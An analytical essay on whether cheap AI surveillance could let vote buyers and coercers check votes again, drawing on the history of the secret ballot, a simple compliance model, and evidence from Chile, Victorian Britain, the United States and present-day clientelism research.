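# Whether pervasive AI monitoring makes vote buying and coerced compliance enforceable again

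## Why a bought or coerced vote has to be checked

Vote buying means giving or promising someone a benefit in return for a particular vote. Voter coercion means threatening someone with a loss unless they vote, or abstain, as told. Many countries outlaw both. Both are also difficult in practice because the voter marks the ballot alone, so the buyer or coercer has to find out afterwards whether the voter complied. The secret ballot, which Australian colonies introduced in the 1850s and most democracies later copied, exists largely to prevent this.

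According to a newer argument, artificial intelligence undoes this protection. Phones and wearable cameras record cheaply, software can match scattered records to a named person, and a model can review more footage than any party could pay people to watch. On this view, anyone who bribes or threatens people could once again learn whether those people complied, in elections and in other private conduct, such as keeping a pledge of loyalty.

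### The terms, and one election that shows most of them

When Ekiti State in Nigeria voted on 20 June 2026, monitors from a Nigerian journalism organisation saw party agents offer up to 15,000 naira a vote in the Ikere area and up to 10,000 in Ijero, according to allAfrica's *Vote-Trading Is an Affront to Credible Democracy* (2026). The agents were acting as brokers, who hand out benefits locally for a party and watch whether voters vote as agreed.

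Party agents in Ekiti asked voters to display their marked ballot papers, which made it easy to see how they voted, according to *Party agents use numbered slips instead of cash for vote buying* (Ogunrinde, 2026). A ballot displayed this way is a receipt, meaning any evidence that would convince another person how someone voted. Voters earned a numbered slip by showing their ballot, and later exchanged the slip for money.

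Coercion doesn't require money. An employer, for example, can threaten to fire staff who don't back a candidate. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists some less obvious forms. A coercer can force a voter to abstain, for instance by confiscating the credentials needed to vote. A coercer can also order voters to choose by coin flip, which shifts the totals even though the coercer never learns how anyone voted. Or coercers can take a voter's secret keys and cast the vote themselves, so they don't need to check whether the voter complied.

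Turnout buying is paying a supporter to go and vote. The broker only has to see who enters the polling station, so the ballot can stay secret. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) describes the practice in New York as a reaction to the introduction of the secret ballot. It adds that operatives may also pay likely opponents to stay home, which a broker can observe just as easily.

Clientelism is the wider arrangement in which parties give individuals benefits in return for political support. For example, a ward politician might find council jobs, election after election, for families that back the party. A payment for a single vote may be one transaction in such a relationship.

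### When a voter complies

Suppose a voter prefers one candidate, but someone is using a bribe or a threat to get them to vote for another. Let v be the dollar value to the voter of voting sincerely, and let L be the loss that the buyer or coercer can impose. L can be a lost job. It can also be a forfeited bribe, since a voter who expected $20 and does not get it is $20 worse off than planned.

Two probabilities complete the picture. The chance of punishment after disobeying is q. The chance of punishment after obeying is f, which is above zero whenever the enforcer makes mistakes or lashes out at random. On average, then, a voter who disobeys ends up with v − qL, and a voter who obeys ends up with −fL. Obeying is at least as good when −fL ≥ v − qL, which rearranges to

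(q − f)L ≥ v

The difference q − f is the detection gap. Better information about the vote can help the enforcer only by widening this gap. If q equals f, the left side is zero however large L is, so even a severe threat gives no reason to obey, because people who obey are as likely to be punished as people who don't.

Suppose a voter values voting sincerely at $5 and is offered a $20 bribe. The gap between a cheat's chance of losing the payment and a compliant voter's must then be at least 0.25. A buyer who withholds payment from 30 per cent of the cheats, and wrongly from 5 per cent of the voters who delivered, just meets that threshold. If the voter instead stands to lose a job worth $10,000, a gap of 0.01 produces an expected loss of $100, twenty times the value of voting sincerely, and a gap of one in 2,000 is enough.

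| Loss at stake | Gap needed when v = $5 | Gap needed when v = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 bribe | 0.25 | none is enough |
| $100 bribe | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 job | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

A $20 bribe cannot move a voter who values voting sincerely at $50, even if the buyer sees every ballot, because the voter gains at most $20 by complying. But a threat to someone's livelihood works with very little monitoring. In *Rethinking Voter Coercion*, Benaloh (2013) argues that if an employer ordered staff to film themselves voting, few would risk their jobs, even if the employer had only a 1 in 100 chance of viewing the video.

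This complicates the claim that AI is what changes things. If 1,000 employees hand over recordings, an employer who watches ten at random creates a gap of about 0.01, and one clerk can do that in an afternoon. A party paying $20 bribes to 1,000 voters who each value voting sincerely at $5 would have to review at least 250 recordings. Cheap machine review therefore matters most to the buyer of cheap votes, since the employer could manage without it.

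The inequality needs two qualifications. First, L depends on when the money changes hands. Once the voter has been paid, L shrinks to whatever the buyer can still take away, such as the payment at the next election. Second, Global Anticorruption Blog points out that people who take the money may feel duty-bound to vote as paid, even with no monitoring. That feeling lowers v, and if it pushes v below zero, the bribe works without any check. Whether vote buying needs checking therefore depends partly on how many voters are like that, which is an empirical question.

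Voters' beliefs about the probability of detection also matter. Princeton CITP's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* imagines a powerful local figure called Big Johnny, a friend of the mayor. A rumour spreads that he can tell how people vote, though nobody knows how, and on election day his cousin is one of the poll workers. Big Johnny doesn't have to do anything to influence votes, because a voter who believes the rumour perceives a detection gap above zero even if the true gap is nil. This is why researchers survey voters about whether they trust the secrecy of the ballot.

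### What a single vote is worth

Judged by its influence on the result, a vote is worth less than the $5 value for sincere voting, low as that may look. In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Brennan and Pettit consider a middle-class American choosing between George Bush and Michael Dukakis in 1988. On what they call very favourable assumptions, the voter has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election and would be $12,000 better off under Bush, so the vote has an expected value of $1. A $20 bribe is worth twenty times as much.

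Something else must mostly hold people to their own choice. Brennan and Pettit suggest several possible reasons, such as being able to tell friends candidly how one voted, solidarity with a class or nation, and the pleasure of being on the winning side. These can easily be worth more than a dollar, and they vary a great deal from person to person, so v does too.

The same arithmetic shows why a buyer who cannot see ballots can give a voter little reason to comply. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that since nobody can verify a vote sold in a secret election, the buyer may have to pay according to whether the candidate wins. But the voter's own choice barely affects whether the candidate wins. If the voter has a 1 in 12,000 chance of being decisive, the detection gap is about 1/12,000, and a $20 bonus for victory gives the voter a reason to comply worth roughly a sixth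 of a cent.

A teenager in Minnesota once offered a vote on eBay with a minimum bid of $10 and got no bids. Benlog's *Understanding the Freakonomics of the Secret Ballot* (2008) quotes the economist Steven Levitt, who took this as a sign that the market price of a vote is close to zero, since one vote almost never decides a presidential election. Benlog replies that no bidder could have confirmed that the teenager voted as promised. One failed auction cannot show which explanation is right, particularly since the sale was a crime, which could also have deterred bidders.

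Brennan and Pettit agree with Levitt's conclusion for large electorates. They want to make voting partly public again, so that people have to answer to friends and colleagues for their choices, and this proposal depends on bribery not returning. They argue that a single vote is worth too little for a politician to pay a plausible price for it, and that there are too many votes to buy. The prices in Ekiti are hard to reconcile with this argument, although the monitors gave no total for the number of votes sold. Brennan and Pettit are more cautious about threats, and single out employers, landlords and union bosses as a distinct danger, as the table above would suggest.

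### Why secrecy has to be compulsory

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on threats and bargaining first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) discusses the secret ballot among cases where losing an ability is an advantage. An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer be frightened into retreat. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which seems cruel to the victims but makes the pirates less likely to collect. Similarly, a voter with no means of proving a vote is "stripped of his power to be intimidated", because voter and bully both know that any punishment would be unrelated to the vote, so q equals f.

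Ballot secrecy protects voters from coercion only if it is, in Schelling's word, "mandatory". If voters could waive it, a coercer would also demand proof of the vote, and refusing would be taken as an admission of disobedience. Under mandatory secrecy, the voter can truthfully say that no proof exists. In a footnote to the 1956 essay, Schelling remarks that the rule is a nuisance to anyone who would like to sell a vote. Shielding people who fear coercion requires accepting that nuisance. Most conduct outside the voting booth has no such rule, so people may choose to prove what they did.

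Benaloh describes a modern version of the same problem, in which giving voters more options also gives coercers more options. If a polling station strictly bans cameras but voters may also vote by post, a coercer can insist on the postal ballot, and the ban protects nobody the coercer has reached.

Benaloh also explains why designers of voting systems tend to treat selling and coercion as one problem. Evidence that convinces a buyer how someone voted would also satisfy a coercer, who can demand it. Conversely, if a system leaves voters open to coercion before the election, a willing seller can go to a buyer and in effect ask to be coerced. Benaloh calls this a rough equivalence, not a formal reduction, which is a strict proof that one problem contains another. In practice, finding 100 willing sellers is easier than frightening 100 unwilling people, and more people can offer $20 than can fire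 someone. So the equivalence covers the evidence, meaning q and f, but L and the cost of recruiting voters can differ widely between buying and coercion.

### The argument in four premises

With those pieces in place, the argument about AI can be stated in full:

1. Corrupt bargains over votes work only if someone can check the vote, or the voter believes that someone can.
2. Ballot secrecy removed the check.
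3. AI monitoring restores it.
4. The available defences cannot block the restored check.

If all four hold, vote buying and coerced compliance become enforceable again.

Not every bought or coerced vote has to be checked. Some voters feel bound to honor a bribe, some supporters are paid only to turn up, and some coercers collect postal ballots and fill them in themselves. The claim about secrecy is also somewhat stronger than what election administrators say. The guide published by the ACE Project says that secrecy makes intimidation and bribery "much less effective", and it notes that badly placed privacy screens may have compromised secrecy at some South African polling stations in 2004.

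Some of the ability to check how people voted returned without AI. In 2013, Benaloh described camera glasses that cost under $20 and could film an entire visit to the polls. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026), which proposes a voting scheme simple enough for the public to follow, assumes that postal ballots and smartphones let voters prove their choices easily. AI could make it cheap to review and match such material, but that claim needs separate evidence.

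The two works differ slightly on defences. Benaloh concludes that no technical means can stop a coercer who gives orders before the vote and enforces them by video. The 2026 scheme provides imperfect protection and relies partly on exposure. A massive vote-buying operation becomes public knowledge, so authorities can respond, if necessary by returning to manual voting. Pressure within a family or a small community stays hidden. Monitors in Ekiti saw vote buying as it happened in seven local government areas, which supports the point about visibility, but it is unclear whether visibility stops anyone.

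No court will order a voter to honour a sale, or a party to redeem a numbered slip. Schelling observed that the right to be sued gives people the power to make a believable promise, and people who strike illegal bargains lack it. "Enforceable" here therefore means self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps its word because breaking it would leave it worse off, through a withheld payment, a carried-out threat or the loss of future dealings. Checking the vote lets the buyer confirm that the voter complied, but the voter in Ekiti holding a numbered slip still had to trust the party to pay.

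## What compulsory ballot secrecy did to vote buying

The second premise, that ballot secrecy removed the check, depends on three historical claims: that buyers and coercers could once see how people voted, that secret ballots prevented this, and that bribery and intimidation declined as a result. The evidence for the first two is good. The third is harder to establish because countries that adopted secrecy were changing in other ways at the same time.

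### How buyers checked an open vote

Until 1872, voters in British parliamentary elections declared their choice aloud. Salmon (2020), in *Elections before the secret ballot*, describes clerks asking each elector to confirm his identity and qualification, sometimes on oath, and then asking how he wished to vote, often while candidates' agents and a cheering crowd looked on. The clerk wrote the choice next to the voter's name, occupation and address. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016) point out in *An Introduction to Special Issue* that this system exposed the vote when the voter spoke and again whenever anyone consulted the archive. For a buyer who consulted the register, q could be close to 1 and f close to 0.

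A surviving poll book from Liverpool in 1830 lists each voter's bribe in the margin. The total on the back is £19,602, or about £1.26 million in 2017 money, according to ECPPEC, a Newcastle University project on electoral history. Some voters whom the candidate William Ewart had bribed voted for his opponent anyway, possibly because they already had the money. Voice voting let both sides keep a running score, which made late votes valuable. History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot* reports that voters who held out until the end of a close contest could get £100 or more.

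Most American states used paper ballots by the mid-nineteenth century, but the parties printed them. Lepore writes in *How we used to vote* that in 1859 no election official in the United States supplied a ballot. Voters got a "party ticket" from a partisan at the polls or cut one out of a newspaper, then climbed a platform and passed it through a window to an election judge. The parties printed tickets in distinctive sizes and colours, so a broker could hand a voter one and follow him to the window. Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, cite an 1892 estimate that 16 per cent of Connecticut's voters were for sale, at $2 to $20 each.

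Germany had a nominally secret ballot from 1871, but the chairman of the election panel put each voter's paper in the urn and could inspect it first. In small urns, the papers lay in the order in which people had voted, so anyone who had noted the order of arrival could work out who had cast each one.

### Which rule closed which check

The Australian colony of Victoria passed its secret ballot law in 1856, and the other colonies followed within ten years. Britain passed its Ballot Act in 1872 and first used it in a parliamentary election at a Pontefract by-election that year. In 1888 Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt the system statewide. Americans came to call it the Australian ballot. The government prints identical papers that list every candidate, officials hand them out only at the polling station, and voters mark them in private. The British Act also voided any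 paper on which a voter had written something that could identify them.

These rules do different jobs, and each one blocks a particular way of checking.

| How a buyer could check | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Hear the vote, or read it in the poll book | Voters use paper, and nobody records names beside choices |
| Recognise a party's ticket by its colour or size | Officials print one uniform ballot and issue it only at the polling station |
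| Watch the voter mark or choose a paper | Voters use a booth or screen |
| Spot an agreed mark on a ballot during the count | Officials reject ballots with identifying marks |
| Match the order of papers in the urn to the order of arrival | Polling stations use a standard urn that mixes the papers |
| Pay for a blank ballot brought out of the polling station | Officials check a numbered stub before the ballot goes into the box |

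The last check in the table works only with officially printed ballots. In chain voting, a broker obtains one blank official ballot, marks it, and gives it to a voter outside the polling station. The voter collects a fresh blank inside, puts the pre-marked ballot in the box, and brings the blank out in exchange for payment. The broker then marks that blank for the next voter, so one stolen ballot can serve all day. When parties printed the ballots, bringing out a blank was not proof of how someone had voted, because anyone could get extras. Under official printing each voter gets only one ballot, so a voter who brings it out blank cannot have cast it.

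Chain voting does not fully prove that the voter voted as agreed, because the voter can spoil the pre-marked ballot by adding a second cross or put nothing in the box. Either way, the broker has at least bought an abstention. Numbered stubs prevent chain voting. The official notes the number when issuing the ballot, checks that the returned ballot has the same number, and tears off the stub before the ballot goes into the box, so that nobody can trace the vote at the count.

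Countries often adopted only some of these rules. Costa Rica introduced the paper ballot in 1925 but left the printing to the parties, and a newspaper predicted "a caricature of the secret ballot". Brazil's voters had private booths for decades before they had official ballots. Sweden moved to paper ballots in most elections in 1866 and required screens from 1911, but the state did not print standard ballots and envelopes until 1970. Parties there still hand out their own ballot papers, and voters can pick one up in full view, so Teorell and colleagues conclude that Swedes who want to prove how they voted can do so. In Britain, illiterate voters told the clerk their choice aloud, often in front of party agents, and a court hearing a disputed election could trace a ballot back to the voter.

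This makes it hard to say when a country adopted the secret ballot, and a study that picks the wrong year will misjudge the reform's effect. It also means that someone who wants to check how people voted does not have to defeat all of these rules, because one reliable receipt is enough and a phone in the booth can supply it.

### Landlords in Chile

Chile allows a better test than most countries because its reform came late and affected some districts much more than others. Before 1958 the parties printed the ballots, and a voter who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. On the big estates of the Central Valley, many voters were *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landowner's property. An owner who expelled a family forced it into migrant labour. In the terms of the previous section, L was very large, so a landlord needed only a small detection gap, and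 party ballots created a large one.

During the debate on the reform, the Socialist senator Martones drew laughter when he said a secret ballot would double his party's nine seats and leave the Conservatives with two or three. The law of 31 May 1958 replaced the parties' own ballots with a single official ballot.

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) compares the results of Chile's 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, lost 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and 30.3 points in those with more. The 14.1-point difference is a rough measure of what the landlords lost. In a regression that gives each municipality its own baseline, the right's share in 1957 was about 6 points higher where inquilinos made up 14 points more of the electorate. By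 1965 that relationship had disappeared. In the province of Colchagua, the right fell from 70.2 per cent of the vote to 22.5 per cent.

Chile required registered voters to vote, so landlords could not respond to ballot secrecy by paying or ordering hostile tenants to stay home. This makes the Chilean result easier to interpret than results from countries where turnout also changed.

Baland and Robinson's study has weaknesses. They did not know how many inquilinos actually voted, so they had to assume how registration varied across occupations while the electorate was growing. Their estimates often lose statistical significance when they allow each province its own trend. In 1961, three years after the reform, the effect was smaller and not consistently significant. They excluded the 1953 election because a populist surge had disrupted the party system. That left only one election from before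 the reform, so they cannot show that the gap between the two kinds of municipality had been stable. The 1958 reforms also banned electoral pacts in some races, and the new Christian Democratic party was courting rural voters, so ballot secrecy may not explain the whole change. I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 14.1 points, but the pattern is what I would expect if landlords had been checking votes.

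Land prices also support this. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* summarises a later paper by the same two economists, who found that the reform cut land prices by about 26 per cent where landlords had this kind of hold over their workers. They interpret this as evidence that estate prices had partly reflected landlords' control over votes. But prices could also have fallen because of fear of land reform, which a stronger left made more likely.

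### Cheaper bribes and paid abstention

The political scientist Christopher Kam collected bribe prices and campaign spending from legal challenges to about 500 British elections between 1820 and 1906. According to Teorell and colleagues, Kam found that the 1872 Act halved the price of a bribe. This fits the second premise, because a candidate who cannot check how someone voted has good reason to pay less for a promise. Rising wages cannot explain the drop, because richer voters should demand more. A larger electorate makes each vote less valuable to a candidate, but the big extension of the franchise came in 1867, five years before the Act.

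The prices come only from bribes that someone discovered and contested, and losing candidates may have had different evidence to offer once voting was secret. *The Market for Votes in Victorian Britain*, a 2008 conference paper, attributes the decline in corruption to earlier changes in the rules on election petitions. Parliament had transferred the trial of those petitions to judges in 1868. The petition rules may have done more than the ballot to make bribery rare.

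Votes still sold for half their earlier price under the secret ballot. Kam found that candidates shifted more of their spending to behaviour they could still observe, through turnout buying and "treating" (free food and drink).

After New York introduced the secret ballot in 1890, its parties turned more to paying people to stay at home, which they could still observe. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically analysed newspaper election stories. According to Guenther's summary, the newspapers reported less vote buying after the reform and more payments to people to stay at home. Newspaper stories are an imperfect measure because they depend on what reporters noticed and editors wanted to print.

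Paying an opposing voter to switch sides moves the margin by two votes, since the buyer gains one and the rival loses one. Paying that voter to stay home moves it by only one, as does paying to bring out a supporter who would otherwise have abstained. Secrecy therefore halved what a successful bribe could achieve, even where the broker could check perfectly who had voted.

Some cheating moved away from voters. Kuo and Teorell studied 465 petitions to the US House of Representatives between 1860 and 1940. As states adopted the Australian ballot, accusations of bribery and intimidation fell, while accusations of padded electoral rolls and stuffed ballot boxes rose. The fall in bribery accusations may overstate the fall in bribery, however, because petitioners choose accusations they can support, and secrecy makes bribery harder to prove as well as harder to enforce.

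Direct vote selling also continued. Ironic Sans' *The Voter Fraud That Time Forgot* recounts a scandal in Adams County, Ohio, about twenty years after the state adopted the official ballot. The judge, A. Z. Blair, wrote about it in 1911 under the title "Seventeen Hundred Rural Vote-Sellers".

### Separating secrecy from literacy, income and the franchise

Researchers have often used turnout to measure the old vote market, on the theory that people who can no longer sell a vote have less reason to cast one. The economist Jac Heckelman applied this to elections for governor in 48 American states. Aidt and Jensen reproduced the result with data from 1870 to 1950 and found that the Australian ballot was associated with a 5.6 percentage point fall in turnout. They compared each state with itself over time, accounted for nationwide changes from year to year, and separated the ballot from other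 restrictions of the period. Poll taxes were associated with a fall of 19 points and literacy tests with a fall of 8.

Voters could hand in a party ticket without reading it, but an official ballot with a list of names tested whether they could read, so turnout could fall even if nobody had ever sold a vote. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) compares two secret ballot designs. "Party column" ballots grouped each party's candidates together, while "office bloc" ballots grouped candidates by the post they sought, so voters had to search for the names they wanted. Between 1870 and 1910, turnout fell significantly in states that used office blocs but not in states that used party columns.

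This seriously weakens turnout as evidence of bribery, but it does not show that secrecy failed to hinder bribery, because a party that switched from paying people for how they voted to paying them to show up could keep turnout just as high.

Aidt and Jensen argue that rising incomes, schooling and city life were already shrinking the vote market, so secrecy should have reduced turnout less in more developed states. Their estimates fit this prediction. The secret ballot was associated with a fall in turnout of about 12 points where people averaged three years of schooling, about 7 points at four years, and none at 5.3 years. But a literacy barrier would produce the same pattern, because an official ballot is hardest for voters with the least schooling.

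Brazil introduced the official ballot for presidential elections in 1955 and extended it to other offices later, though some rural areas still used candidates' own ballots in 1970. Gingerich (2019), in *Ballot Reform as Suffrage Restriction*, used municipal returns to test whether the change freed dependent voters or shut out people who could not read. Blank and invalid votes rose, which Gingerich takes as a sign that many poor and illiterate voters had effectively lost the vote. In the University of Virginia's *Assessing The Historic Pitfalls of One of Democracy’s Best Tools*, Gingerich calls some such reforms "wolves in sheep's clothing". The right also lost seats in Congress, as it did in Chile. A fall in the old elite's vote is therefore weak evidence that dependent voters were freed, unless the number of valid votes holds up.

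The old Brazilian ballots had also let politicians check their brokers. Gustavo Capanema, a legislator from 1946 to 1970, kept records that Gingerich later studied. Political Science Now's *Can Politicians Buy Votes?* explains that brokers could accurately report how many voters they had delivered, and Capanema used past results to decide where to spend. An official ballot weakened this check, so a party might pay a broker who had kept the money or exaggerated their following.

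Income creates another problem, because it affected when countries adopted the secret ballot. Across Western Europe, its English-speaking offshoots and the American states, Aidt and Jensen found that richer places tended to adopt it earlier, but found little sign that extending the franchise brought about the reform. They explain the effect of income by arguing that bribes had become expensive, so politicians who had relied on them resisted reform less. If so, comparing elections before and after reform overstates the effect of secrecy, because prosperity had already caused some of the decline in vote buying. The comparison between Chilean municipalities is less exposed to this problem, and Kam's price result goes in the opposite direction from what rising incomes would produce, so these two studies carry more weight than the turnout figures.

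### The case for voting in the open

Some democrats opposed the secret ballot on principle. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a voter has a duty to choose what is best for the public, much as a juror has a duty to reach an honest verdict. Voting, like any other public duty, should therefore take place "under the eye and criticism of the public". Mill conceded that thirty years earlier the main evil had been coercion by landlords, employers and customers, which secrecy would have prevented (quoted in Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt, 2022, *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*).

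Brennan and Pettit rebuilt the case for public voting without relying on a sense of duty. They distinguish voting for whatever one prefers overall from voting for what one judges best for everyone. Because one vote rarely matters, a voter in a secret booth has little incentive to do either carefully. When votes are public, someone who wants other people's respect will tend to choose a candidate they can defend in an argument, which pushes voters towards judging what is best for everyone.

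Mainz and colleagues collect several replies. Bernard Manin argues that open voting makes private rewards and punishments matter more. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme defends secrecy because vulnerable voters need to express a judgement without anyone dominating them. Jørgen Elklit and Michael Maley point out that pressure within families often falls between illegal coercion and ordinary persuasion, so the law is little help. Annabelle Lever argues that voting is a private matter, and that making people reveal their votes would violate their privacy even if nobody punished them.

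Before 1958, a Chilean inquilino (tenant farm worker) voted under observation, chiefly by a landlord who could evict the family and did not need to be persuaded by a good argument. That is a problem for Brennan and Pettit's mechanism, which depends on an audience of rough equals. They can fairly reply that many workers today could find another job, though that is less true of a worker whose visa, housing or pension depends on one employer.

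Losing secrecy to surveillance would also differ from the open voting that Mill wanted. A public poll book let anyone see that a whole estate had voted alike and confront the landlord about it. If an employer or a party collects recordings privately, no one else knows how people voted. Voters could be punished for their choices but would not have to justify them to the public.

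## Whether vote buying depends on checking votes

Secret ballots roughly halved the price of a bribe in Victorian Britain, but parties still buy votes in countries that have had secret ballots for decades. *The Puzzling Practice of Paying “Cash for Votes”* (Murugesan and Tyran, 2023) cites a 2009 survey in Brazil in which 28 per cent of voters said they had recently received an offer for their vote. It also reports that about 40 per cent of Ugandan voters took substantial sums at the 2016 elections, averaging a quarter of the monthly minimum wage.

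People also underreport vote-buying offers when interviewers ask directly. Researchers in Turkey therefore gave one group a list of harmless items and a second group the same list plus one about vote buying, and asked each person only how many applied. The difference between the two averages suggested that parties had approached more than a third of the electorate in 2011, about twice the share who admitted it when asked directly.

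If vote buying depends on checking votes, a buyer who cannot check ballots should get little for the money. Researchers have four main explanations for why buyers pay anyway. Brokers may learn through social ties how people voted, parties may be paying for turnout, recipients may feel bound to return a favour, and voters may wrongly believe they are being watched. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a broker could rely on all four in a single village, but they lead to different predictions about cheap AI monitoring.

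### Brokers who know their neighbours

According to Global Anticorruption Blog, one party operative in Argentina claimed to know how his neighbours had voted from whether they could look him in the eye after the election. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes, 2005) theorizes that parties that depend on handing out benefits gain this kind of knowledge by embedding themselves deeply in voters' social networks, which lets them infer individual votes despite the secret ballot. They can then threaten to punish people who vote for someone else.

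Stokes models vote buying as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the party and voter deal only once, the voter does best to take the money and vote as they like. The party foresees this and pays nothing, even when both would prefer the trade. If they expect to deal again at every election, the voter could lose future payments by breaking the deal.

A simplified version, which is not Stokes's own, shows how much this helps the party. Suppose the party pays b before each election and permanently cuts off anyone it catches disobeying. The voter values a payment at the next election at a fraction δ of the same payment today. Voting as told costs the voter v each time, so the arrangement is worth b − v per election, and losing it costs δ(b − v)/(1 − δ). If the party never cuts off an obedient voter by mistake, the voter obeys when

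q × δ(b − v)/(1 − δ) ≥ v

With $20 payments and δ = 0.8, a voter who values sincere voting at $5 stands to lose $60 if caught cheating. The party then needs to catch only one cheat in twelve, compared with one in four when it can only withhold a single $20 payment. A voter who values sincere voting at $20 or more never obeys, because the arrangement leaves them no better off. So on this theory brokers should look for poor people, to whom $20 matters more, and for mild opponents. Murugesan and Tyran cite evidence from Argentina, including Stokes's, that parties do target the voters they expect to respond.

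Simeon Nichter argued in 2008 that Stokes's Argentine survey data fit turnout buying better than vote buying. Argentine parties also printed their own ballots at the time, as Chilean parties did before 1958, so some brokers may have seen which party's ballot a voter took.

Brokers can also buy votes without knowing how any individual voted. Rueda (2017), in *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation*, argues that brokers make future payments depend on published results, so a group that took the money but didn't vote as agreed gets nothing next time. This only works where officials publish results for small groups, because it is hard to detect a few people breaking the deal in a large total. Using survey data and reports from election monitors and citizens, Rueda found more vote buying in Colombia where polling stations were smaller on average.

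Small polling stations are probably more common in the countryside, where people are poorer and brokers know more of them, so any link between station size and vote buying may not be causal. Rueda and Ruiz offer some help with this problem. They use the Colombian rules that fix the size of polling stations to estimate how vote buying affects the conduct of elected officials. Stations on either side of a threshold in those rules should differ in little except size, and the method makes sense only if size itself affects vote buying.

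Brokers probably cannot do any of this across a whole country. Kiewiet de Jonge, in *Beliefs about Ballot Monitoring in Latin America*, calls learning enough individual votes to matter "an enormous undertaking". Justesen, Bøttkjær and colleagues, in *Vote buying, beliefs, and the secret ballot*, cite several researchers who think African parties in particular lack the organisation for it. If vote buying now depends on local knowledge, machine review could supply the capacity that brokers and parties lack.

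### Paying for turnout

In 2004, five Democratic Party operatives in East St. Louis, Illinois, offered poor residents cigarettes, beer, medicine and $5 to $10 to vote, and courts convicted them for it. One testified that without a reward people "wouldn't come out". The operatives were buying turnout, so they did not need to see anyone's ballot.

In *Varieties of Clientelism*, Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter describe turnout buying as one of four strategies that a party can combine. The strategies differ in whom the party pays and in how much each successful payment changes its margin over the opposition.

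| Strategy | Who gets paid | What the party wants | Net votes gained | What a broker must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | An opposing or indifferent person who would vote anyway | A vote for the party | 2 | The ballot |
| Turnout buying | A supporter who would stay home | Attendance | 1 | Attendance |
| Abstention buying | An opposing or indifferent person who would vote | Absence | 1 | Attendance |
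| Double persuasion | A non-supporter who would stay home | Attendance and a vote for the party | 1 | Attendance and the ballot |

They illustrate the choice with a party that has $100 and twelve people it could pay, three for each strategy. The prices are $10, $40 and $50 for vote buying, $10, $20 and $35 for turnout buying, $10, $30 and $35 for abstention buying, and $10, $25 and $40 for double persuasion. A sensible party buys the cheapest net votes first, so it pays the $10 person in each strategy, then the $40 person for vote buying and the $20 person for turnout buying. That uses up the $100 and gains eight net votes.

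If the party cannot check ballots at all, and each person responds only to the strategy listed for them, it can buy turnout from two supporters for $30 and two abstentions for $40. The next person costs $35 and only $30 is left, so the party ends up with four net votes. In this example, ballot secrecy halves the net votes the money buys and shifts all the spending to turnout and abstention. In Gans-Morse and colleagues' formal model, stronger secrecy similarly leads parties to buy more turnout and more abstention.

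Surveys rarely show which strategy a party used, because interviewers tend to ask only whether someone received a gift during the campaign. A food parcel given to a loyal supporter who might otherwise stay home looks the same in the data as one given to an opponent. Some of what researchers have recorded as vote buying must therefore be turnout buying. Turnout buying cannot explain all of it, because party agents in Ekiti asked to see marked ballots, which they had no reason to do if they only wanted people to show up.

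### Recipients who feel obliged

Some people may vote as paid simply because they took the money. According to Murugesan and Tyran's summary, Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter tested this in Paraguay after the 2006 municipal elections. They used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back, to measure how strongly each villager returns favours. They also asked the middlemen who handle bribes to guess the character of individual villagers, and the guesses matched the measured behaviour well. A villager one standard deviation more inclined to return favours was 44 per cent more likely to receive an offer.

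That result shows whom brokers approach, but it doesn't directly show how those people voted. Brokers would have little reason to seek out people who return favours unless this won votes, so the study supports the idea that vote buying works through obligation. But a villager who returns favours may also believe that the middleman can find out how they voted, and Finan and Schechter could not rule this out in the field.

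In *Incomplete Political Contracts with Secret Ballots*, Kamei studied elections without vote monitoring in a laboratory at the University of York, where 476 students took part in 2016 and 2017. Each group of seven had two candidates, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and five voters between them. A voter earned 100 units minus half the squared distance between their position and the winner's, so someone at position 3 earned 95.5 units if the nearer candidate won and 75.5 if the other did. The winning candidate received 300 units and the loser 100. In one version, candidates could pay voters before the election. Nobody learned how any individual had voted, and each group met only once.

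A purely selfish voter would accept both bribes and vote for the nearer candidate, and a candidate who expected this would pay nothing. But candidates offered their five voters an average total of about 70 units, and voters tended to favour whoever had offered them more. The payments changed the winner in two of the eleven groups. Voters turned down about 10 per cent of the offers, and Kamei suggests that some felt guilty about taking money for a vote they did not intend to give.

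Only 5.5 per cent of these voters, about three of the 55, were offered a bribe large enough to outweigh their preference between the candidates. For the rest, bribe and preference conflicted little or not at all. The experiment is therefore thin evidence that obligation between strangers can override a real preference. The evidence is stronger when the same seven people hold ten elections together, because candidates' offers per election were 64 per cent higher than in the single election and stayed high, and voters more often faced a real conflict between bribe and preference.

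A field experiment in the Philippines also found that promises nobody can enforce affect behaviour. Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2014) invited voters to promise not to take money for their votes. Most agreed, and vote selling fell by 10.9 percentage points in the race with the lowest stakes. The promise worked better in races where the bribes were smaller, which suggests that people keep such promises unless the bribe is large enough.

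### Recipients who ignore the bargain

If obligation were strong and common, handouts would change election results, and in many places they don't seem to. Murugesan and Tyran review several studies of this. A comparison of surveys from before and after Uganda's 2011 elections found little sign that the money had worked. Jenny Guardado and Leonard Wantchekon found that cash handouts had little or no effect on turnout or vote shares in Benin's 2011 presidential election, and they later reached a similar conclusion from surveys around 17 African elections between 2000 and 2005. Evidence from Kenya and Argentina gives more support to the view that handouts work.

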